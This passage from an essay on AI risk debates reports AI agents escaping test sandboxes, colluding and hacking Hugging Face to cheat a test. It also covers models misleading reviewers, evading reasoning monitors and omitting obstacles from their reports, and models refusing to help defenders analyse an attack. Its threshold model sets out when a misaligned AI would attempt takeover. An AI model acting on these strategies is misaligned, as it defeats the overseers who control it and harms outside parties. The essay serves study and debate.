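Systems with different flaws might also cooperate against people, which researchers call *collusion*. Each would have to expect to gain more from the other AI systems than from its owners. Simon Lermen, commenting on another LessWrong post, *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, suggested that an intelligent agent's best move is usually to cooperate with agents of similar intelligence, which would not include humans. A participant in the discussion of Barak's post described how an AI that wanted power might be as helpful as possible at every job except supervising its own copies or allies. A company would see excellent work everywhere else and have no obvious reason to doubt the AI's supervision.

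The engineer Eric Drexler answers this worry in his essay *Applying superintelligence without collusion*. He argues that cooperation among AI systems isn't automatic, and that people can make it difficult by using systems that differ from one another, giving each a narrow task, limiting what each knows about the rest, and rewarding some for finding fault with the others' work. A system that checks one design and then stops has little opportunity to collude.

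Variety among AI systems can make a plot much harder to keep secret. Suppose a plot stays secret only if none of ten systems reports it, and each has a 20 percent chance of doing so. The plot stays secret about 11 percent of the time if the systems decide independently, but 80 percent of the time if they are copies of one model that always make the same decision.

Drexler's arrangement is harder to maintain because companies make money from the opposite, AI that works for days, remembers what it has done and coordinates with other AI. One critic in the thread also objected that keeping people in charge of enough decisions would slow everything down and let less careful rivals get ahead. Copies of an AI have already cooperated in the UK evaluation, where the Claude agent created a second agent to vouch for its malicious code. But recruiting a copy of itself is easier than winning over a rival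 company's AI.

Guards also need to see what other systems are doing. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. Mowshowitz expects monitoring of written reasoning to lose its value soon where it matters most, but accepts that monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. None of this amounts to collusion, but it does make it harder to rely on one AI's account of what another is doing.

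### If the leader is the dangerous one

A commenter who agreed with much of Barak's argument thought things would probably be fine if many countries and companies reached superintelligence together and most of their systems were aligned. But the commenter expected power to be much more concentrated, and argued that misaligned AI is easier to build than aligned AI, so careful companies would be slower and the most powerful systems at any given time would be misaligned. Barak replied that customers need AI to do what they ask, so companies have good commercial reasons to spend money on alignment. Others answered that a scheming AI would seem just as useful until it was too late.

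Both points can be true, because customers reward the alignment they can see. A model loses sales if it ignores instructions, but not if it follows them while waiting for an opportunity to disobey.

According to *We're not on track to explore the whole design space*, the most intelligent model will take about ten times as much compute to train as the tenth most intelligent. That gap helps the defenders if the leader is aligned and the tenth-best system goes rogue, but it puts them well behind if the leader goes rogue. Barak's argument, however, depends mainly on the compute available for *running* AI. The owners of weaker models could run a great many copies, and a rogue leader would have to get hold of enough computers to match them.

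One participant put the chance that AI could feasibly speed up its own development through better software alone at about 55 percent. The same participant argued that even if AI went from von Neumann's level to superintelligence in six months, that could be long enough to win a war against it. The defenders would need to be ready when the six months began, so Barak wants companies to devote a fixed and fairly high share of their compute to safety research and monitoring at all times, instead of waiting to do the safety work with a better AI.

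### Smart enough to help, too weak to rebel

Aligned AI could also help by doing the research that makes the next system safe. Joe Rogero, who wrote the LessWrong post that Lermen was discussing, argued in October 2025 that this hope depends on a combination of abilities that will never exist in practice. He was answering a thought experiment of Greenblatt's, in which AI systems that reliably want what their developers want also outperform the best human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy. Rogero's argument runs as follows:

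1. An AI that could solve alignment would be extremely capable, perhaps capable enough to take over the world.
2. Its instructions would contain conflicts and ambiguities, so it would have to be good at working out what competing aims add up to.
3. It would apply the same skill to its own aims, especially since its job would be to spend years thinking about the motives of AI systems.
4. It would therefore discover that its aims were not quite those of humanity, and would have a reason to stop helping.

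Rogero argues that weaker systems would not solve the problem either. He quotes a colleague who expects them to admit that they are stumped, be confidently wrong, visibly make no progress, or know that helping isn't in their interest. He thinks that even if some level of ability were just right, companies racing one another would not stop there. He gives them a 2 percent chance of finding that level and staying there.

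Shlegeris replied that he isn't assuming the AI would be unaware of its own misalignment. He thinks people could get useful work out of an AI that knows it is misaligned, while watching it closely enough to stop it from doing serious harm.

Greenblatt accepted more of the argument. He agreed that the systems in his thought experiment would be a serious threat if they were misaligned, and that they would often come to understand their own motives, but he asked why Rogero assumed those motives would be bad. Rogero answered that the premise required it, because anyone who could already build a powerful AI with good aims would not need its help. Greenblatt replied that people would only have to align a system just good enough to take over the research, not one vastly more capable than themselves, and each system could then build a slightly better successor.

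Rogero thinks aligning weak AI is little different from aligning strong AI, since nobody knows how to build specific goals into either. He also thinks partial alignment adds almost no safety until the problem is nearly solved. If he is right, Greenblatt's plan fails at the start. But people often rely on employees and institutions whose aims only roughly match theirs, and Rogero would need to show why an AI that does research must match them so much more closely. He answers that a much more intelligent agent with slightly different aims would see a reason to seize power, but this assumes the agent cares enough about the difference to take the risk.

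The window can also be widened. Let *S* be the ability an AI needs to make real progress on alignment. A level of ability that is both useful and safe exists if *S* is below the takeover threshold θ(*W*), where *W* again stands for everything else in the world. Rogero is probably right that *S* is high, but better monitoring and tighter control of computers raise θ, even if no AI becomes more trustworthy. He is also pessimistic that a company would stop inside the window with competitors close behind, and that pessimism is easier to share.

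Lermen used digging as an analogy for the remaining disagreement. Alignment might be like digging through sand, where thousands of AI workers can each remove a bucketful, or the workers might hit solid rock, where having more of them, all of ordinary ability, would not help.

### What AI safety researchers can do so far

Experiments in 2026 gave some idea of how much alignment work AI can do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a way of retraining the model, wait for a separate AI to approve the code, train the model for about half an hour and look at its scores. It could not see the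 test questions or copy behaviour from a stronger model.

For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the agent had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the *geometric mean* of the results from three to five such tests, which is the *n*th root of the *n* results multiplied together. This measure penalizes uneven progress. Results of 90, 90 and 10 percent have an ordinary average of 63 percent but a geometric mean of 43 percent, and a single result of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

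The best methods achieved 96 percent of the possible improvement on *reward hacking* (gaming a target instead of doing what the user wants), 82 percent on deception, 41 percent on power-seeking and 26 percent on flattery. They also improved results for all ten problems on a test unknown to the agents, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. But the researchers had only one attempt and could not learn from the results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison shows that AI can search cheaply through many ideas, but it does not show that AI's ideas are better.

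The team caught 39 attempts by agents to cheat among 1,601 methods. Most were repeat runs of an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans. None of this affected the reported results, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

Rogero's argument concerns AI that aligns its own successors, and one experiment came closer to that. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early, mostly unaligned version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the measured safety gap, compared with 72 percent for Anthropic's full training process. It showed no sign of wanting to sabotage the job. But the stronger model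 was ahead by only 2 points on an index where both scored above 150, and the team didn't check whether the improvement would survive long training for high scores on other tasks, which is the kind of training Christiano worries about.

Earlier in the year, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked AI agents to work out how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its supervisor, a problem that resembles people supervising a superintelligence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000, nine agents had recovered 97 percent of the performance that the strong model lost by not learning from correct answers. The agents worked on a set of chat data for which the researchers had the correct answers and could score every attempt, but nobody will have correct answers when the strong model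 is a superintelligence.

AI does much worse when there is no score to improve. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good safety research proposals from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Human safety researchers scored them, argued about them in pairs and scored them again. The final test kept only 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt strongly and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

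Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with 50 percent for random guessing and an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers. With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about 10 points. Fable 5 agreed on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, but on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models did worse when two proposals answered the same question because they gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

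The human standard is also questionable. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, and experts can agree and still be wrong. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Still, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, though they were among the best models on practical tasks. Models can apparently be good at running experiments without being good at judging which ones are worth running.

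*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using AI to run huge numbers of experiments, with measurable results, on methods for checking AI, including methods for catching AI that is scheming. People could then use the best methods to judge research that has no obvious score. This could work if the experiments include the kinds of deception that matter.

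Chen and colleagues see two obstacles to that. Their agents can improve only what somebody has already learned to measure, so they can't work on a failure that is new, or that was too minor in weaker models for anyone to test. The more serious failures may also appear only when an AI works on its own for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. Safety research would then slow down just as AI became more capable, and the defenders could lose their lead even if they all stayed aligned.

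## Would people learn enough from earlier AI failures?

People can only measure failures that have happened, so it matters a lot whether dangerous ones show up early. A *warning shot* is a harmful but survivable AI failure that alerts people to a larger danger. Critics of the simplified scenario expect several warning shots before any AI can take over. Some of their opponents expect none, and others expect people to misread the ones that occur.

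### Many Bobs

In September 2025 Barak posted quick responses to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Yudkowsky, Greenblatt and others argued with him in the comments. Barak thinks the book draws a sharp line where AI progress is continuous. He says AI's abilities have grown quickly but without sudden jumps, and different skills pass the human level at different times, so he sees no single moment when a helpful assistant turns into something nobody can stop. He adds that AI is not yet perfect at anything, so it is unlikely to be perfect at hiding its aims.

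Barak responds to the example of Bob, the coworker tried out as a mock dictator, by saying that there will be many Bobs. The first ones will do small programming jobs. Later ones will do an intern's work, then a senior employee's, then manage teams of other Bobs, and one may eventually run a real town or province. For nobody to notice a problem in advance, every Bob would have to seem perfectly helpful at every stage while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak doesn't rule this out but thinks it very unlikely. If AI ends in disaster, he expects people to have "had many shots and missed them all".

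He doesn't predict that things will go well. He accepts that people might explain each failure away, and that if the AI systems running the world's infrastructure all turned malicious together, they could cause any amount of damage, including extinction. But he expects the harm to grow roughly exponentially before then, as AI's abilities do. The length of the tasks AI can finish, for example, has been growing about fourfold a year. If the worst AI accident killed ten people one year and the toll quadrupled each year, it would take about 15 years to kill everyone, and people would have a worse accident to consider every year.

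Yudkowsky replied that people would still have to cross from Before to After, however gradual the progress. Another commenter thought that present safety methods make disasters less frequent but no less severe. On that view, the catastrophe could come early in those 15 years, without a series of smaller disasters first.

Barak answered that a method that has worked on a long series of problems, each slightly harder than the last, deserves some trust on the next one. He also said there is no single decisive test for which everything else is practice, because companies already use AI for real work and keep widening its responsibilities. This is a reasonable description of how AI's abilities grow, but an AI's reasons for behaving well can change abruptly even while its abilities grow smoothly.

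### An AI that waits

One commenter gave a simple example of how an AI could attempt a takeover with no earlier sign of trouble. In the example, the AI's chance of success rises by one percentage point a day, and it makes its attempt only when it believes the chance has reached a certain level. If that level is 23 percent, the AI behaves perfectly for 22 days and attempts a takeover on day 23, even though its ability grew at a constant rate.

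A cautious company could try to provoke an early attempt by making the AI overestimate its chances. In the commenter's example, the company persuades the AI that its chances are 5 points better than they are, so the AI acts 5 days sooner.

| Level at which the AI acts | Day of the attempt if nobody fools it | Day of the attempt if the company fools it | Real chance that the earlier attempt succeeds |
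|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 23 | 18 | 18% |
| 50% | 50 | 45 | 45% |
| 99% | 99 | 94 | 94% |

Provoking an AI that acts once it has a 23 percent chance of success is dangerous. If the company did this three times and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.77³, or about 54 percent. An AI that waits for near certainty is even more dangerous to provoke, because its first attempt would almost certainly succeed. The company also wouldn't know the AI's threshold or be able to read its estimate of its own chances, and retraining it after a failed attempt might only teach it to wait a few days longer.

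The commenter admitted that a real AI might not decide this way, but the example shows how the chance of a warning shot depends on when the AI acts. If an AI judges its chances accurately and acts once its chance of success reaches *L*, its first attempt fails, and so warns people, with probability 1 − *L*. An AI that acts at a 10 percent chance gives a warning nine times out of ten, and one that waits for 95 percent gives a warning one time in twenty. So this dispute, like the earlier one about chatbots' good behaviour, is about how patient a misaligned AI would be.

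Some misaligned AIs might have reason to act early. In the example, an AI whose makers will replace it after 40 days never gets better than a 40 percent chance of success. If its successor will have different goals, it gains nothing by waiting longer, and it might prefer a poor chance to none. Companies often replace their models. Barak describes a related case, in which an AI already runs a decent-sized company and could use it for its own ends. If no misaligned AI ever gives itself away, this one must ignore the opportunity and keep pretending to be aligned so that some later model can take over the world.

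Greenblatt asked Barak to suppose instead that scheming AIs are perfectly allied, so that each would be just as happy for a successor to take over. Each could then wait without giving up its goals. Another commenter suggested that an AI might bring this about if companies use it to write training material for the next model. It could pass on its goals through that material, and would then lose very little by being replaced.

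Greenblatt also argued that scheming could be hard to study even with plenty of time. Suppose every schemer above some level of ability can hide reliably, but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only schemers that hide badly, and would have to apply what they learned to ones that hide well. Barak agreed that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but thought researchers could learn something useful from present models, even if only that the problem was getting worse.

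### A thousand copies

Barak's other reply was that the threshold example treats AI as a single agent. A company runs huge numbers of copies of its model, and several companies have models of similar ability. Even if every copy weighs its chances correctly, one of them may take a risk and lose.

If each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1 percent chance of acting early, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If they all decide alike, the chance is 0.1 percent. The copies might also fall into groups that reason alike because they share a task or instructions, which would put the chance between these two figures.

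| How 1,000 copies decide | Chance that at least one acts early |
|---|---|
| All alike | 0.1% |
| In 10 groups | 1% |
| In 100 groups | 10% |
| All independently | 63% |

People can learn from an early attempt only if they notice it. If they notice one in five, the 63 percent falls to about 18 percent. But copies keep making decisions, so even ten groups would have a good chance of producing a visible attempt if they faced a new temptation every day for a few years. Barak's reply is therefore strong if the AI is a little careless and weak if its copies all conclude every time that they should wait.

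### Training models not to scheme

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), published the same month, describes the best-known experiment on removing this kind of behaviour. OpenAI ran it with Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers looked for *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, and found them in leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

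They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. The principles include reporting any violation and refusing any task the model can't do honestly. To check that the training carried over to new situations, other researchers separately built tests with more than 180 situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

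A few serious failures remained, including cases where trained models reasoned correctly that they should not lie and then lied anyway. On conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, where a model might claim to have fixed a program when it hadn't, the training cut deception only from 31.4 percent to 14.2 percent. OpenAI warns that the two kinds of test use different methods, so their results aren't directly comparable, and says it doesn't fully understand why the improvement was so much smaller on these conversations.

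The models may have recognised some of the tests. A model schemed more when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from its written reasoning, and less when they added such thoughts. The training also made models more aware of tests, as ordinary training to improve their abilities does.

If the training had changed only how often o3 noticed a test, and o3 always behaved well when it noticed, it would have to notice about 97 percent of tests to bring the measured rate down from 13 to 0.4 percent. That is a lot, and OpenAI suggests only that awareness explains some of the drop, so there was probably some real improvement. But we can't tell how much from the 0.4 percent figure alone.

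Barak helped write the study and cited it as evidence that people can observe scheming and work on it. In the same exchange, one of his co-authors drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He expected the rate of visible misbehaviour to fall to zero as models got better at recognising tests, and everyone to mistake that for progress.

### Chalk for a doomed climber

If safety training removes only the visible failures, it could be worse than no training at all. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, turn this worry into a general argument against safety measures. They begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb to a height from which falling could kill her, so a kind onlooker should refuse. Their argument about AI has the same shape:

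1. AI will at some point suffer a serious safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures make us expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make matters worse.

The conclusion that we should abandon AI safety is hard to believe, so they present the argument as a puzzle and ask which premise to give up. An optimist rejects the first, expecting safety to improve faster than danger grows. They reply that people with ordinary human failings will write the rules and the code, and that getting close to perfection is disproportionately hard, just as hitting the centre of the bullseye is harder than hitting the dartboard. Using AI to improve safety would not guarantee safety either. If AI's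 power to protect and its power to harm were evenly matched, the balance would fluctuate, and a brief bad spell could be enough for a catastrophe.

The argument can hold even if failure isn't certain. Suppose that without a safety measure, one accident will kill 10,000 people. With the measure, there is a 90 percent chance of no accident and a 10 percent chance of one that kills 10 million. The measure raises the expected number of deaths from 10,000 to one million.

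This calculation leaves out what happens after the early accident. A climber with a broken ankle may give up climbing, but AI companies have usually resumed development within weeks. Unless the first accident changes how they work, refusing the chalk adds an accident without preventing the later one. Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that people might learn more from a serious fall than from a scrape, and so might prevent later falls. On that reply, an early failure is valuable only for what people learn from it.

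The argument also applies to some safety measures much better than to others. It fits training that stops a model from misbehaving in tests but leaves its aims unchanged, which is like the climber's chalk. It fits monitoring less well, because monitoring reveals failures while they are still small, like somebody on the ground shouting that the climber's foot is slipping. Cappelen and colleagues themselves discuss nets and cushions, measures that limit the damage when AI fails and so don't depend on preventing the failure.

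### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 a large AI failure tested several of these predictions. OpenAI had given about 700 agents ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and use security flaws by itself, and meant them to stay in an isolated environment. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, they turned an internal software store into an unauthorised message board, worked together to get round the restrictions, and between 8 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on the test, and BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that they had correctly worked out that Hugging Face held the answers.

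Smaller failures had come first, as Barak would expect. The behaviour that led to the break-in emerged in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they needed were missing or broken. The training sometimes rewarded them for it. This fits Paul Christiano's account of training for high scores better than a story about alien aims.

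People missed these signs and the break-in itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week later. Hugging Face had detected the intruders with its own AI.

Outside testing gave no warning either. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of it dated 9 July, in the middle of the attack, which found no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. The assessment could still be right, since an unreleased research model did most of the damage and neither model seems to have been hiding a long-term plan. But evaluating a single model is little help in predicting what hundreds of agents will do together.

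The incident is also evidence about whether copies make the same decisions. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that some agents refused to join in because attacking Hugging Face would be unethical, while others tried to manipulate their fellow agents by pretending to have authorisation. So very similar agents can decide differently, which counts in favour of Barak's argument about numbers. However, the refusals did not alert OpenAI, and a copy that only refuses to join a plot is much less useful than one that reports it.

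This episode partly tests a prediction Daniel Kokotajlo made ten months earlier in the exchange with Barak. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. He didn't expect any AI to scheme against its own company, seize its data centre or win its leaders' trust, and then cause more trouble before anyone caught it. If he did expect such incidents, especially repeated ones, he would think people had several chances to learn to control AI of that power.

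The July agents evaded their company's controls, coordinated in secret and attacked an outsider before anyone stopped them. But they were trying to get answers to a test and had no apparent use for power beyond that. Their case is good evidence that clumsy misbehaviour becomes visible early, but weaker evidence that misbehaviour would become visible early in an AI with a reason to be patient.

### What the companies changed

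OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. It set stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development, isolated its test environments more thoroughly, restricted internet access, tightened control over its model files, and put much more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* adds that OpenAI paused some frontier training while it improved security, and changed its alignment training to teach agents to stop when a task is broken or impossible.

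Better isolation makes the same kind of escape harder whatever the agents want. The change to training matters more in the long run but is much harder to evaluate, because an agent could learn either to stop or to look as if it had stopped. Monitoring could show which it had learned, but only while the agents' written reasoning accurately reflects their thinking.

OpenAI's disclosure also led a competitor, Anthropic, to review its own security tests. Anthropic found that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, because a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, a model attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that the models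 mistook the attacks for part of the test, that the review covered 141,006 evaluations, and that the earliest breach dated from April.

Nobody noticed the hacks for three months. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, said, "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them". Google and Meta have since acknowledged similar incidents, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected them. The number of warning shots people know about evidently depends on how hard they look, so a period without any known warning shots is weak evidence of safety.

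Anthropic's response included real-time monitoring, stronger isolation and stricter controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). These fixes are sensible because the Claude incidents were mainly a failure of the humans who set up the tests. People can learn less about alignment from these incidents than from the OpenAI case, where the agents got past restrictions that were actually in place.

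The attack also exposed a flaw in an existing safety measure. When Hugging Face asked leading Claude models to help analyse the attack, they refused, because their safeguards did not distinguish between studying an attack and launching one. Hugging Face turned to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. Anthropic had added the safeguards to make misuse harder, but they also hindered the defenders. A scenario set in a frozen world leaves out this kind of learning.

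In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how people could draw a misleading lesson from early AI failures. In his scenario, driverless trucks crash and military drones shoot civilians, and investigators blame the machines' poor judgement. Smarter machines have better judgement and fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. That conclusion holds until a machine is smart enough to behave well for strategic reasons.

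Figures published in December 2026 are consistent with both Bostrom's story and a more optimistic one. The security company Gray Swan, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measured how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios. The last column shows the probability that an agent would cheat at least once in ten equally tempting tasks, assuming the tasks are independent.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated | Chance of cheating at least once in ten tasks |
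|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Over 99% |

The two Google models' failure rates differ almost eightfold, so developers can apparently bring these rates down. One of Barak's critics had said he would be more hopeful if failure rates were near zero on problems companies already claim to control. Another immediately warned against trying to push the rates to zero, because falling rates look like progress whatever their cause.

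The model with the lowest rate in the table recognises tests more often than its predecessor did. In November, OpenAI also reported that an earlier Astra model had quietly done worse work on safety research, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. A rate of 0.8 percent is good news for people who use the model to write programs, but it is only about as informative as the 0.4 percent in the scheming study about what the model would do if it had a real chance to gain power.

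### How long the lessons take

The speed of AI progress matters here because learning from failures takes time. Three and a half months passed between the first signs of trouble among OpenAI's agents and the company's full report on 26 August. Anthropic took a similar time to find its earliest breach, and another month to set out its response. Researchers have long argued about how fast AI will progress. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether AI would be able to improve itself very quickly, a possibility they called "foom".

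In Barak's account, self-improvement would accelerate if each model could train its successor with only a fraction *c* of the computing power its own training required. If the first model takes 8 months and *c* is one half, the next ones take 4 months, 2 months, 1 month and so on. The total is 8/(1 − *c*) months, which is 16 months when *c* is one half and 80 months when *c* is 0.9. The formula breaks down at that limit because training always takes some time. If *c* is 1 or more, the total has no limit and training times never shrink.

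With *c* at one half, the third model takes less time to train than OpenAI needed to understand its agents. Companies would be reading the report on one model while running the next, and soon the one after that. With *c* at 0.9, they would have several years in which they could learn from each model before running the next. The value of earlier failures therefore depends heavily on *c*, which nobody has measured.

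In 2025 Barak saw little sign of the faster case. Progress in AI had relied on more electricity and chips, and new data centres take time to build. He expected AI's help with research mainly to keep progress on its existing course, since companies can't keep hiring at the present rate. Kokotajlo agreed that progress would be fairly continuous, but thought it would still be too fast for many useful failures to happen first.

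Newer evidence gives somewhat more support to Kokotajlo's view. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied by type of task, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

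These figures don't amount to a runaway process. Suppose that AI could do 46 percent of all research work instantly. People would still have to do the other 54 percent, so research would go 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. Researchers probably also hand over the tasks that suit AI best. But AI's share doubled in seven months, and the speed-up grows quickly as that share rises. At 90 percent, by the same calculation, research would go ten times as fast.

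*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only even odds that AI that could replace those researchers would arrive before 2029.

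The forecast moved so far in one step that it could move back, and it rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. If it is roughly right, though, people have perhaps one or two more cycles as long as the one that followed the July break-in before AI does most of the research itself. That would leave much less opportunity to learn than Barak's gradual series requires.

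### Buying time

People can respond to a warning by slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

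*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that a six-week pause at Anthropic would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the pause and its rivals keep working. A longer pause, or one that several companies observed, could achieve much more.

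The forecasters' figure measures only one benefit of the delay. Six weeks spent on better isolation and monitoring before a large training run may prevent a failure during that run, even if the most dangerous systems arrive on almost the same date. Amodei also said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and it is encouraging when a company acts without a disaster to warn it. But 14 days would have been far too short to uncover the Claude breaches of April, so the waiting period will help only if people spend it looking hard for problems.

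### If a new method arrives

All of this assumes that the earlier failures come from systems much like the dangerous one. Barak thinks that if superintelligence requires a completely different approach from scaling up current AI, people should expect it later and worry less about current AI. A critic answered that Barak had left out the possibility that scaling might be enough and a better method might still turn up at any time, because researchers are pursuing so many. A sudden jump in ability could then make today's safety techniques useless.

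Barak objected that this position is anti-empirical, because evidence can't persuade anyone who expects an unknown breakthrough to use everything people have learned about building AI and nothing they have learned about controlling it. The critic denied being immune to evidence, citing existing results that suggest methods such as training on people's ratings will fail in more powerful systems.

Barak is right that the possibility of a breakthrough shouldn't cancel every lesson. A test environment that really is cut off from the internet would contain an AI with unfamiliar internals much as it contains a familiar one, at least until the AI is much better at finding flaws. But monitoring written reasoning would stop working if the new system reasoned in a form that people couldn't read, as Sable does. Using AI to do AI research also makes an unexpected method more likely, because AI can try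 far more ideas than people can.

Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares say the argument doesn't depend on a jump. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Clara Collier's review, argues that catastrophe would still be the most likely outcome if AI improved fairly slowly. It points out that the AI in the book's story can't improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only long after humanity has lost control. The patient AI in the threshold example would be just as patient if progress were slow. But slow progress would also give people more models to examine and more time between them, and each replacement would give a misaligned AI another reason to gamble early. How much that helps depends on whether an AI would see its successor as a rival or as another chance to get what it wants, and neither side had direct evidence about that.

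## Would the surrounding world and its technology limit a superintelligence?

An AI that waited patiently for its chance would still have to act in a world of laboratories, factories and other people's computers. Objectors argue that even a superintelligence would meet obstacles there that intelligence alone couldn't overcome. They also argue that people will have much better defences by the time anyone builds one.

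These claims are in tension. If the world is slow and awkward to change, it will delay the people installing the defences as well as the AI. An objector who relies on both claims has to explain why the delays would hurt the AI more than the defenders.

### What thinking can't supply

Ball objects to people using the word "superintelligence" to win arguments by definition, and he also argues that intelligence itself has limits. He defines it as the ability to find patterns in data, so a more intelligent system finds more accurate patterns or finds them from less data. He is sure that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves, and suspects they will do it within ten years. But he thinks intelligence is different from knowledge. He says Aristotle was surely cleverer than he is, yet he would beat Aristotle in a biology exam. He also doubts that a baby with an IQ of 1,000, brought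 up by Aristotle, would invent all of modern science.

The comparison to a baby is slightly unfair, because an AI would start with everything people have published since Aristotle. But Ball thinks going further would mostly require experiments, which take time and money however clever the experimenter is. Businesses learn in the same way, by starting up and seeing whether customers come.

Some knowledge also isn't on the internet. Ball's example is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced computer chips. Taiwanese law forbids publishing some of what the company knows. Other knowledge exists only in how its employees work together, so no single engineer could write it down or sell it.

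This is a serious obstacle for an AI that has to build a chip industry from nothing, but a much smaller one for an AI deployed at TSMC, which could read the engineers' messages and watch how they fix problems. An AI that already had enough chips to take over could also put off dealing with the obstacle until afterwards.

### The rivers of a dry planet

Ball's main example is a planet with mountains and no water, which is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. Someone shows a superintelligent AI a map and asks exactly where every river, lake and ocean will be in 50 years. Ball says no computation could reach the answer sooner than the planet does. He takes this idea from the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who uses the term *computational irreducibility* for processes whose result can only be learned by going through every step.

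A small error in the map shows why the task is so hard. A pebble can decide which way a trickle runs. The trickle cuts a channel, and the channel draws in more water. Suppose, for illustration, that errors double every year:

- An error of one centimetre grows to about 10 metres after 10 years and 10 kilometres after 20.
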